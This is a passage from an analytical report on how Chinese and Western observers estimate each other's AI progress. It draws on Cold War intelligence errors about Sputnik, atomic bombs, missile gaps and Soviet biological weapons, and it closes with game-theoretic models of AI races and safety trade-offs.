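Papers have also become a less complete guide to Western AI. In spring 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, a London-based AI laboratory, had made it harder for staff to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules, according to the report as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher told the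 newspaper that they could not imagine the laboratory releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, if it had invented the design now.

On general indices, the best Chinese models were around three months behind in late 2026. A six-month embargo is about twice as long as that gap, so a Chinese engineer who learned of a method only from an embargoed paper would be reading about work that was at least six months old.

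The restrictions may also have affected what outsiders learn about weaknesses in AI models. Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work that made Google's own models look worse, and work on flaws in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it still shares hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind Tightens Research Release amid AI Competition*. Both accounts can be true, since a laboratory that publishes hundreds of papers can still withhold the few that matter most to its competitors. Safety information can also arrive late. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (2025).

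Westerners outside the AI laboratories face most of these barriers too. The barriers affect Chinese estimates more because the strongest closed models are American, and because Chinese researchers have fewer former classmates and colleagues inside the laboratories than Americans do.

Secrecy about a company's reasons can mislead even a well-informed reader. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. In mid-2025, he claimed that the letter was why OpenAI had still not released GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime and seemed worried that a modest improvement would disappoint people. Huang had followed the subject for years, so a language barrier is unlikely to explain the mistake.

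### How Chinese experts judge the gap

Chinese estimates of the gap vary about as much as Western ones, and most do not mention unreleased models.

| Source of the estimate | Date of the text | Estimate | Allowance for unreleased American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Z.ai | January 2026 | The gap may be widening | Perhaps, depending on the translation |
| Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba | January 2026 | 20% chance that a Chinese company leads in three to five years | Indirect, through computing power spent on research |
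| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | January 2026 | "Quite high" chance of the same | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | Three to six months behind | None, since it compared V4 with released models |
| Zhang Yaqin, Tsinghua University | October 2026 | Two to three months behind | Not mentioned |
| Yu Xiaohui, formerly of CAICT | October 2026 | "Broadly comparable" in basic capabilities | Not mentioned |

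Tang told the January summit that releasing open models made Chinese developers feel good but had not narrowed the gap as much as they imagined. In ChinaTalk's translation, he explains that American models are mostly closed. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, he refers instead to many American models that their developers have not released. Only eWeek's wording suggests that Tang was allowing for models outsiders may not know exist, since anyone with an account can test a closed model that is on sale.

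Lin called even a 20% chance of a Chinese company taking the lead "very optimistic". American computing power might exceed China's by ten to a hundred times, Lin said, and OpenAI and others put a huge amount of it into next-generation research. Lin's own team used the vast majority of its computing power to meet delivery commitments. If that is right, comparing products on sale will understate what the American laboratories are preparing.

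By the autumn, the public estimates had become more confident. Zhang said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged, and that the gap had since narrowed to two or three months, about one model generation. Yu thought Chinese models could even have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks. China Daily, a state newspaper with reason to prefer good news, quotes both in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Even so, Zhang's figure is close to the lag Western analysts found on general indices at the time. The article opens with a 3% gap calculated by Bloomberg Intelligence and cites rankings by Artificial Analysis, so Chinese readers get some of their evidence about the gap from the same Western sources as everyone else.

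Tang also seems to have become more optimistic. When Elon Musk predicted that Chinese models would catch up with Claude by early 2027, Tang replied that it would happen sooner, according to *Musk*, a post by WDSEGA on a site for programmers. But Z.ai had gone public in January, so Tang, its founder, had commercial reasons to sound confident. Tang's pessimism earlier in the year is therefore more persuasive than the later optimism.

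Mythos shows roughly how much unreleased models could matter. Anthropic's staff had the preview about six weeks before the April announcement, and the public got Fable 5 about two months after the announcement, in June. A reader who dated this level of American capability by public release alone would have placed it about three and a half months too late. Accepting Anthropic's published results in April would have reduced the error to about six weeks. Chinese companies also delay releases, which would offset part of the error in a comparison of American and Chinese capability.

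### Concern, marketing or containment?

Chinese commentators disagree about why Western companies and researchers talk about AI safety. Some think the concern is sincere, others see it as a sales strategy, and others see it as an attempt to hold China back. The reactions to Mythos in April 2026, many of which ChinaTalk translated, include all three views.

The technology outlet GeekPark published a pseudonymous article defending Anthropic's decision. It argued that disclosing the threat would prompt companies to improve their defences, while releasing the model could set off a catastrophe, but added that nobody yet knew whether this judgment was correct. A Chinese cybersecurity researcher using the name Wen'an also thought it sensible to let large companies check their own systems first.

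Safety may not have been the only motive. GeekPark reported in the same article that Claude had suffered a large outage on the day of the announcement, and a company short of computing power would have another reason not to sell its most demanding model widely. DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish unflattering research also suggests that commercial interests can override openness about risks.

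Founder Park was much more cynical. It imagined Amodei warning that "evil nations" would soon be able to attack computer systems on a large scale, then selling protection to companies that shared Anthropic's values. "Collecting protection money makes money too," its writer said. Cyber Zen Heart was more moderate. It noted that access to Mythos would cost much more than Claude Opus 4.6 and that Anthropic might soon go public, but thought the limited release reflected both real concern about safety and a wish for pricing power.

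Commercial motives are a plausible explanation for the price, but a less plausible one for the warnings of danger. British and American government testers later found that the best American models could fully exploit about half of the software flaws in one benchmark, so the ability was real. Anthropic also promised Glasswing participants $100 million in free usage and gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a time. Chinese companies that gain nothing from Anthropic's publicity have taken similar precautions, such as the staged release of GLM-5.3 that Concordia AI reported.

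The containment reading has the most political weight. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC wrote that Glasswing completely excluded Chinese companies, which would have to find and fix the same software flaws without help. They expected the gap in AI security to widen. Anthropic's positions encourage this reading. Amodei wants advanced chips kept out of China and has accused Alibaba of training its models on Claude's output. The Next Web calls Anthropic the American lab most hawkish on China. Some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI", though many of them still use it.

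Chinese state media say that China "does not pursue technological blockades", and analysts told the German broadcaster DW that the government is promoting "open source" and "inclusive AI" as an answer to closed American models. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, pointed out that China also hopes to create foreign markets for its technology. The message of openness has become harder to reconcile with China's draft controls on exporting its own AI.

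The IDC analysts showed that Glasswing harms Chinese companies, but that does not prove Anthropic intended the harm. The programme shut out nearly every company in the world, including most European ones. The limits on Fable 5 applied to all users, and some of the angriest critics were American. The policy analyst Dean Ball called the hidden restriction "shockingly hostile". Some Western safety advocates also want agreements with China. In April 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on existential risk with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, and a widely syndicated Chinese commentary stressed his proposal for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons.

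Western safety work has varied motives. In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner openly argues for American dominance, so Chinese readers who see containment in it are not misreading it. They would be wrong to assume that everyone who signed the pause letter, including Huang, shares this motive.

Chinese readers do not necessarily become more sympathetic when they read the originals. A discussion of "AI 2027" on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, drew more than 155,000 views, and its participants appear to have used the English text. Hu Yiming took the possibility of rapid progress seriously but criticised the scenario's strong anti-China framing, especially on chip controls. Cui Simo and Zhao Ling dismissed it as "semi-science fiction", perhaps written to influence American policy. Arima Kana gave it more credit because of Kokotajlo's record of accurate forecasts. Zhihu users may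 not be typical, but they complained mostly about passages that popular Chinese summaries had removed. Self-censorship may therefore have made Western safety arguments more acceptable in China than faithful translations would have.

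## When have rival powers misjudged each other's science and weapons?

During the twentieth century, rival powers both overestimated and underestimated each other's science and weapons. Secrecy, budget interests and the habit of expecting a rival to think like oneself usually contributed more to these errors than language did.

The famous cases show how estimates fail but not how often, because historians write less about estimates that proved right. In one success, American analysts followed the development of a single Soviet electronic tube, and specialists visiting the factory noticed that it was making the tube unusually fast. According to the CIA's account, this evidence led analysts to predict a new air-defence radar, including its purpose and frequency range, before it appeared in 1959.

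### Sputnik's published frequencies

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. That June, the Soviet magazine *Radio* had told amateur radio operators to listen for two one-watt transmitters sending short dashes at about 20 and 40 megahertz. American trackers had prepared for 108 megahertz, the frequency agreed for an international research programme. According to *Soviet Communications Journals as Sources of Intelligence*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency, Americans would have been better prepared if they had read *Radio* as carefully as the Russians did. An English version of the magazine's articles appeared later (ARRL, *Sputnik 1's 60th Anniversary is October 4*, 2017).

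This was a real language failure, but a narrow one, because English readers could already learn that a satellite was coming. The Space Review describes an *Aviation Week* report from October 1956 in which a Soviet professor predicted a satellite 24 inches across and weighing about 100 pounds. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds, but the predicted diameter was almost exactly right. In June 1957 the *New York Times* reported that the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had said the rockets and equipment were ready. In an estimate from that March, since declassified, American intelligence also judged that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite in 1957. The public was surprised mostly because it had not been paying attention, much as with DeepSeek in 2025.

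After the Sputnik launch, many Americans concluded that their scientists had been ignoring Soviet research. *U.S. Fails To Use Soviet Science Reports* (1957), a press summary of a *New York Times* article, described thousands of Soviet reports sitting unused in the Library of Congress. Officials considered 200 Soviet publications important to American scientists, but government programmes were translating only 30.

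The article also compared an American office of 35 people with a Soviet information institute that it said had 2,300 permanent staff and 20,000 part-time translators and abstractors. The two had different jobs, since the American office handled only research done under US government contracts. The figure of 20,000 may also have been too high. Two years later, *Scientific and Technical Information as One of the Problems of Cybernetics* (Vleduts, Nalimov and Styazhkin, 1959) put the institute's freelance abstractors at 12,000, but did not give a number for translators.

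### Did Americans repeat published Soviet research?

The *New York Times* also claimed that American government and industry were paying to rediscover facts the Soviet Union had already published. The best-known example concerns relay circuits, networks of electrical switches used in telephone exchanges and early computers. As the story is usually told, American researchers spent years and a lot of money on a problem that a Soviet paper had already solved.

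One claim of duplicated research is too weak to use as evidence. *Language and Machines* (1966), a National Academy of Sciences review of government translation, cites an article about the claim, subtitled "The Birth of a Myth", by Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard computer scientist who served on the review committee.

The paper behind the story may be A. G. Lunc's three-page *Priložénié matričnoj buléskoj algébry k analizu i sintézu réléjno-kontaktnyh shém* of 1950, which applied a form of algebra to relay networks, but that link is unproven. Bell Labs published work on the same method in *Boolean matrices and the design of combinational relay switching circuits*. This overlap does not show that Bell Labs wasted its time, or that a translation would have changed its plans. Americans could also have learned of Lunc's paper from an English-language review published in 1956.

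Some duplication of research must have happened, as it does even between laboratories that share a language. Nobody seems to have established how much of it translation would have prevented.

### What the translation programmes found

The United States had begun translating Soviet science well before Sputnik. According to Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017), the American Institute of Physics launched an English edition of a leading Soviet physics journal in 1955 with government money, and a commercial publisher was already selling others at a profit. Sputnik brought more support, and in 1958 Congress told the National Science Foundation to set up a Science Information Service and develop better ways to make scientific information available.

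Estimates of what Americans were missing varied as much as estimates of Chinese publications do now. House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960) includes two:

| Source | Soviet output (words a year) | Translated (words a year) | Share translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | 780 million, science and technology only | 53 million | 6.8% |
| Survey for IBM | 27.7 billion, all books and periodicals | 26 million | 0.09% |

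The shares differ by a factor of more than 70, mainly because IBM's survey counted everything from novels to newspapers as output. IBM was also developing translation machines, so it benefited from a large backlog. A third, more useful calculation in the same survey showed that translators were meeting about 15% of what the intelligence agencies said they needed.

By 1966 the National Academy of Sciences had concluded that there was no shortage of translators. The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. It could have handled two and a half times the existing demand for translation from Chinese. Witnesses told the Academy's committee that there were too few analysts to use more translated material. A shortage of analysts may matter again now that machines can translate Chinese documents cheaply.

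The committee also doubted that everything was worth translating. In one study, referees for American journals said they would have accepted 23% of the articles they assessed from translated Soviet journals in biophysics, 31% in physiology and 76% in cancer research. Dismissing the missing papers as poor would therefore have been mostly right in biophysics and physiology but wrong in cancer research.

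The committee thought it futile to guess what people might later want to read, and criticised the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division for giving away translations that might find no readers. In 1971 the division translated a book by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev on how edges scatter radio waves. Soviet authorities had allowed its publication in 1962 because they saw no military value in it. A few years after the translation, Denys Overholser, an engineer at the American aircraft company Lockheed, used Ufimtsev's equations to predict how strongly an aircraft made of flat panels would reflect radar. That work led to the F-117 stealth aircraft. Overholser's manager, Ben Rich, later called the book the breakthrough, though Lockheed still had to write the software and build the aircraft. One useful book does not justify translating thousands of others, but existing demand was a poor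 guide to this book's value.

The American translation programmes of the Cold War also helped make English the language of science. Physics Today, drawing on the historian Michael Gordin, explains that they let scientists in countries such as India and China follow both American and Soviet research by learning only English. This is one reason why Chinese researchers can now read American work so easily.

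### An early contest over AI

Machine translation was one of the first practical goals of AI research, and its supporters used the Soviet programme to argue for more money. In 1960 a CIA witness told Congress that the Soviet effort was considerably larger than the American one but had too little computer time to put its theories into practice. Léon Dostert, who led the machine translation programme at Georgetown University, thought even this understated the Soviet effort. He submitted evidence of 700 to 1,000 Soviet specialists working on about 50 languages, with some systems already in operation. But Soviet papers were largely theoretical and mentioned very few computer experiments.

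Dostert depended on federal grants, so his account deserves some suspicion. The number of specialists is also an unreliable measure of results, as his own programme showed. After eight years of work, Georgetown still needed people to correct its machine translations, and the corrected versions cost more than ordinary human translations.

The word "cybernetics" caused a problem much like that of *anquan*. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed it in 1948 as the name for a science of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Baltic Worlds' *The cybernetics scare and the origins of the internet*, the word took on a much wider meaning in the Soviet Union, where a movement to reform science and society adopted it. An American who counted Soviet cybernetics projects would therefore have included many that had little to do with building better computers. In 1962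 Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned that an all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give Moscow a tremendous advantage. But the Soviet leadership never fully funded the national computer network that its cyberneticians wanted.

Visits to a rival country did not always improve understanding. When the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum attended a conference in the Soviet Union in 1960, speakers presented nearly 300 papers in five days, with interpreters translating sentence by sentence. The papers had been available beforehand, and Feigenbaum found the discussions mostly uninformative.

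### Silence and the atomic bomb

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign physics journals in a library in Voronezh. He had helped discover that uranium nuclei can split on their own, and he wanted to see how others had responded. He found no responses, and American papers on nuclear fission had stopped, although physicists had published nearly 100 papers on the subject in 1939 alone. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

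Flyorov was right, but the silence had begun before the United States had a large bomb project. American physicists started withholding fission papers in 1940 because they feared helping Germany. Their government was then spending very little on uranium research and did not commit to a full-scale effort until late 1941. If Flyorov had drawn the same conclusion in the autumn of 1940, he would have greatly overestimated the American programme.

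The value of silence as evidence depends on how likely it would be without a secret project:

**odds after silence = odds before × (chance of silence with a project ÷ chance of silence without one)**

Suppose Flyorov began with even odds that there was a bomb project, and thought silence was 90% likely if there was one and 10% likely if there wasn't. The silence would raise the odds of a project to 9 to 1. But the war had also moved many American physicists into radar research, which would have reduced their publications anyway. If silence was 60% likely without a project, the odds would rise to only 1.5 to 1. The complete disappearance of one busy topic was better evidence of a project than a general decline would have been.

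Flyorov's letter was probably less important than it is in the popular story. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report that a uranium bomb was feasible, and historians generally give espionage more weight in the Soviet decision to resume uranium research in September 1942.

Silence about AI is harder to interpret. A laboratory may hold back papers for commercial reasons, as Google DeepMind reportedly has, or it may have little to report, as was perhaps the case with Wu Dao 2.0.

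The Allies made the opposite mistake about Germany. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938, Werner Heisenberg was one of the world's leading physicists, and Germany controlled uranium stocks and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors. Many scientists in the Allied bomb project feared that Germany was ahead. But German officials had decided in 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to affect the war. They kept reactor research going on a small scale, and no German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction.

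During the Second World War, Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist working in Britain, checked the lecture lists that German universities published. Most physicists seemed to be teaching their usual courses in their usual places, which would have been odd during a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. British intelligence became fairly confident before the Americans did that Germany had no large bomb project.

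The Allied error was partly due to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will see and respond to a problem as one's own side would. American physicists had persuaded their government that a bomb was possible and urgent, and they expected Heisenberg to have done the same. Caution also played a part, because if a German bomb might decide the war, even a small chance of one justified an American project. The Allies therefore had better grounds for pursuing their own bomb than for believing that Germany would build one.

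In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos, which followed the Allied armies into Europe, established that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not close to one. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, reached this conclusion in Strasbourg after reading the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The American bomb project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined it because of the German threat, left soon afterwards.

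German scientists underestimated American progress on the atomic bomb. In August 1945 the British were holding Heisenberg and several colleagues in a country house and secretly recording them. When the scientists heard that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, they at first refused to believe it, because they had assumed that nobody else could have built one when they had not.

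The United States underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Analysts had underestimated how much uranium it could obtain and how much its spies had learned.

### The bomber and missile gaps

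In July 1955 Western observers in Moscow saw what looked like a large fleet of new Bison heavy bombers, probably because the same aircraft flew past twice. American analysts soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960, with some estimates as high as 800. It actually had fewer than 200, while the United States had more than 500 B-52s.

Aerial photographs soon undermined the forecast. In July 1956 the new U-2 spy plane photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and analysts found no Bison bombers at any of them, according to the CIA's declassified history of the aircraft. Because the photographs were secret, the public argument about a bomber gap continued despite this evidence.

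The missile gap followed the same course on a larger scale. After Sputnik, American estimates projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. The declassified estimates for 1961 show how far the American services disagreed about launchers that already existed:

| Estimate | Soviet intercontinental missile launchers |
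|---|---|
| Air Force, June 1961 | At least 120 |
| Main text of the national estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Army and Navy, June 1961 | Only a few |
| Revised national estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Actual number | 4, not counting test pads |

Satellite photography explains most of the fall in the US estimate of Soviet long-range missiles between June and September 1961. The first successful Corona satellite mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Photographs from later missions covered the areas where missiles were most likely to be and showed very few.

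The missile forecasts were too high for several reasons. Analysts first estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make, and readers took this as a forecast of how many they would make. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival will act as you would, also contributed. American planners would have built a large force as soon as they had a working missile, but the first Soviet missile was huge and slow to fuel, so Khrushchev built only a few and waited for better designs.

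The service estimates also matched the services' interests. The Air Force, which ran the American bomber and land-based missile programmes, gave the highest figure, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The low estimates were nearly right, but this doesn't prove that the Army and Navy had better analysis, since they would have had a reason to favour a low number whatever the truth was.

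By the time the photographs showed that the Soviet Union was behind, the United States had already expanded its missile programmes. Khrushchev's bluff had helped bring about the American lead he was trying to hide.

### Forecasts that were too low

In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in the journal *Foreign Policy* that US defence secretaries had usually underestimated future Soviet deployments of missiles and bombers. He compared the forecasts they gave Congress during the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Even the top of the forecast range reached the actual number in only nine of 51 comparisons. His findings challenged the impression, left by the missile gap, that American analysts always exaggerated the Soviet threat. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles and the United States just over 1,000.

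Critics replied that Wohlstetter started the count after the missile gap, and so left out the most famous overestimate. The 51 comparisons were also not independent, because many covered the same Soviet build-up in successive years. And they counted only launchers, which left out areas where Americans had overestimated Soviet technology, such as missile defences and multiple warheads.

These objections weaken the claim that underestimates were the rule, but the 1960s forecasts for launchers were still too low. Analysts may have overcorrected after the missile gap. They also tended to assume that Soviet leaders would be content to match the American force, as Americans thought sensible. This mirror-imaging contributed to the low forecasts, although it had helped make those of the 1950s too high.

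### The hidden biological weapons programme

Underestimating the Soviet biological weapons programme was a far more serious mistake. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then expanded its programme. Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines, ran much of it. Estimates of the programme's total workforce reach about 60,000.

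Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the ban on biological weapons, but they did not know how large its programme was. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but a Russian-language émigré magazine in West Germany soon reported an accident at a military laboratory. In 1980 the US government asked Moscow for an explanation. Foreigners could read the magazine's accusation but could not visit the city to check it.

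Some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. An unrelated dispute made them more sceptical of their own government. In 1981 the US government accused Soviet allies in South-East Asia of spreading a toxic "yellow rain", but Meselson and others presented strong evidence that the samples were bee droppings.

Defectors supplied most of what outsiders had missed. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western agencies had thought. Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. That year Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk that mapped the victims' locations and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, so the anthrax had come through the air.

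Photographs had disproved the missile gap, but they could not have exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. A fermenter can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and both kinds of factory look alike from above. Each side also wrongly assumed that the other thought as it did. Many American officials considered biological weapons of little military use and found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union would invest so much in them. Alibek recalled that Soviet scientists assumed the Americans were cheating too.

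In 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its biological facilities. Inspectors visited some of the civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them. Outsiders still lack a full account of the Soviet biological weapons programme, more than 30 years after the first defection.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's industry ministry launched a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason with knowledge and understand ordinary language. Feigenbaum, by then a leading AI researcher, warned in a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck that Japan might take over the computer industry. The US military started its own large AI programme that year, and Britain and the European Community also funded programmes.

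Japan's Fifth Generation computer project produced experimental machines and trained many researchers, but it fell far short of its goals and ended in the early 1990s with little commercial effect. Foreign readers had treated its goals as a forecast of what Japan would achieve, much as they later did with China's 2017 AI plan. The organisers had announced those goals at an international conference and published many papers in English, so the language barrier does not explain the mistake.

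Congress treated the Japanese language as a barrier to American competitiveness. In the Japanese Technical Literature Act of 1986, it required the Commerce Department to monitor Japanese technical publications and make important ones available in English. This was useful for companies trying to learn manufacturing methods, but it would not have helped anyone judge whether Japan's Fifth Generation computer project would succeed, because the project's own researchers did not know.

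### What caused the errors

The cases differ in how much each cause contributed:

| Error | Language | Secrecy | Institutional interest | Mirror-imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing Sputnik's frequencies | Main cause | None | None known | Some: trackers expected the agreed frequency |
| Overestimating the German bomb project | Very little | Large | Small | Large |
| Overestimating Soviet missiles in 1961 | Very little | Large | Large | Large |
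| Underestimating Soviet biological weapons | Very little | Main cause | Unclear | Large |
| Overestimating the Fifth Generation project | Small | Small | Large | Small |

Language was the main cause of only one of these errors, the one about Sputnik's frequencies, which a magazine had published. For the others, the information needed was either secret or did not yet exist. Soviet technical journals were fairly reliable on what they covered, and contained much less exaggeration than Khrushchev's speeches. NSA judged that engineers writing for other engineers had little reason to deceive them, and allowed only for a small "bragging factor".

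Secrecy let the Allies imagine a German atomic bomb that did not exist, and it also hid a Soviet germ weapons programme from them. Whether analysts overestimated or underestimated a rival depended on what they already expected. An analyst could repeat either mistake by assuming that Chinese laboratories must be racing towards AGI because American ones are, or that they do no safety testing because they publish little of it.

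### Where the comparison with AI fails

Released AI models are much easier to examine than Cold War weapons. American analysts could not obtain Soviet missiles to test. The closest equivalent came in 1976, when the pilot Viktor Belenko defected to Japan in a MiG-25. Analysts had feared it was an agile, long-range fighter, but when they took it apart they found a heavy, short-range interceptor built largely of steel. Outsiders get a similar opportunity each time a Chinese company releases a strong open-weight model, and they can begin testing it within hours. An overestimate of a released model should not last for years, as the missile gap did.

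Unreleased models are harder to count than missiles. A missile needed a launcher, a railway line and a large site, all of which a satellite could photograph. A trained model is a set of files that a company can copy or move without any visible sign. Satellites can reveal a data centre, such as Huawei's site at Horinger, but they cannot show whether its chips are used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions. Photographs of Biopreparat's laboratories likewise revealed little about the work inside.

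Counting AI systems, even if it were possible, would be less informative than counting missiles. Two hundred missiles threatened roughly twice as many targets as 100, whereas 200 copies of a weak model may not do what one strong model can. American analysts also had several years to correct their missile forecasts before the Soviet Union built a large force. When the gap between the best Chinese and American models is only a few months, an estimate can be out of date before anyone can check it.

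## How does misjudging a rival change a race?

In simple mathematical models of a race, a developer that overestimates its rival may give up more safety than it needs to, while one that underestimates its rival may leave room for a reckless challenge. Theorists disagree about whether the danger would fall if rivals knew more about each other. In American AI policy, estimates of China seem to have affected the timing and details of decisions more than their direction.

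### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

**score = capability − safety**

The team with the highest score wins. Whether its AI then causes a disaster depends on its own precautions:

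**probability of disaster = 1 − winner's safety**

A team values winning without a disaster at 1 and any disaster at 0. If a rival wins without a disaster, the team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When there are only two teams, a short calculation shows how careful the leader can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by D in capability and chooses safety s. The rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D, which is then also its chance of avoiding a disaster. If the rival lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore prefers to race if:

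**s − D > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D ÷ e**

The leader can raise its safety level to D ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1, before the rival prefers to race. Armstrong and colleagues give the same level for teams that know each other's capabilities. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, so the average gap between two teams is µ ÷ 3. This leads to their formula for the average risk, 1 − µ ÷ (3e), which holds as long as µ is smaller than e.

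### Can knowing more make a race more dangerous?

Armstrong and colleagues compared what happens when teams know no team's capability (not even their own), only their own, or every team's. They conclude in their abstract that the danger increases as teams know more, but their detailed results are more mixed. The table applies their formulas to two teams with an enmity of 0.8. A higher µ means that capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

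| What the teams know | Average risk, µ = 1 | Average risk, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 38% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 35% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but companies that test their own models every day can't realistically choose it, which leaves secrecy or openness. Openness is slightly safer than secrecy when µ is 1 and more dangerous when µ is 2.

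Under secrecy, only teams with low capability take large risks, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. Such wins become rare as µ grows. Under openness, the leader takes large risks whenever the rival is close behind, even if both teams are very capable.

These results are about missing information rather than false information. In this model, a team that can't see its rival's capability still knows the range it comes from, so the team isn't biased in either direction. Analysts who misjudge China or the United States often are biased in one direction.

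### What a wrong estimate does

An invented example shows the effect of a biased estimate. Suppose the true lead is 0.4 and the enmity is 0.8. The leader chooses its level of safety based on its estimate of the lead. The rival knows the true lead and responds to the leader's choice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of openness, by contrast, every team knows the capabilities of all teams and knows that the others know them.

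| Lead the leader believes it has | Leader's safety | Winner | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Leader | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.50 | Leader | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.45 | 0.56 | Rival | Just under 0.16 | About 84% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | Rival | Just under 0.35 | About 65% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | Rival | Just under 0.60 | About 40% |

A leader that overestimates its rival, believing its own lead is only 0.2, cuts its safety to 0.25. It wins, but the risk of disaster is 75% instead of 50%. The extra risk was unnecessary, because the rival could not have overtaken the leader even by taking no precautions.

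A leader that underestimates its rival and believes it is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.75. The rival can then win with a safety level just under 0.35. Winning this way is better for the rival than losing, which would be worth only 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. The risk of disaster rises to about 65%, and the leader also loses the race.

The leader does better for itself by overestimating its rival than by underestimating it. Its expected value is 0.5 if it estimates its lead correctly. This falls to 0.25 if it overestimates the rival and believes its lead is 0.2, and to 0.07 if it underestimates the rival and believes its lead is 0.6. The value of 0.07 is what the leader gets when a fairly reckless rival wins. A leader unsure of its position might therefore sensibly err towards overestimating its rival, even though this makes a disaster more likely for everyone.

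Oddly, the last two rows of the table show that being slightly overconfident is more dangerous than being very overconfident. A slightly overconfident leader is still hard to overtake, so the rival has to abandon nearly all its precautions to do it. If the leader is so overconfident that it chooses complete safety, the risk is lower than with a correct estimate. These results depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. The numbers illustrate the model's logic and don't estimate the actual risk from any AI project.

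### Misjudging a rival's safety work

Losing to a careful rival is better than losing to a careless one. In the model, losing is worth:

**rival's safety × (1 − e)**

Suppose the rival's safety is 0.6, but a team believes it is 0.2. With an enmity of 0.8, the team values losing at 0.04 instead of 0.12. It would accept a 96% risk of disaster to avoid losing, compared with 88% if it had judged the rival correctly.

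Misjudging a rival does more damage when the teams are less hostile to each other. With an enmity of 0.5, the mistake lowers the value of losing from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises the risk a team would accept from 70% to 90%. Bitter enemies gain so little from each other's safe success that misjudging it hardly changes the risk they would accept.

A Western analyst could make this mistake by taking the lack of published safety tests as proof that Chinese companies do no testing, and a Chinese reader could make it by regarding all American talk of safety as marketing. However, the calculation assumes that the speed needed to win stays the same. In the full model, a careless rival is also faster, so a team that thinks it can't catch up might not try.

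### Adding luck to the race

In real research, the better team doesn't always get there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. For two states:

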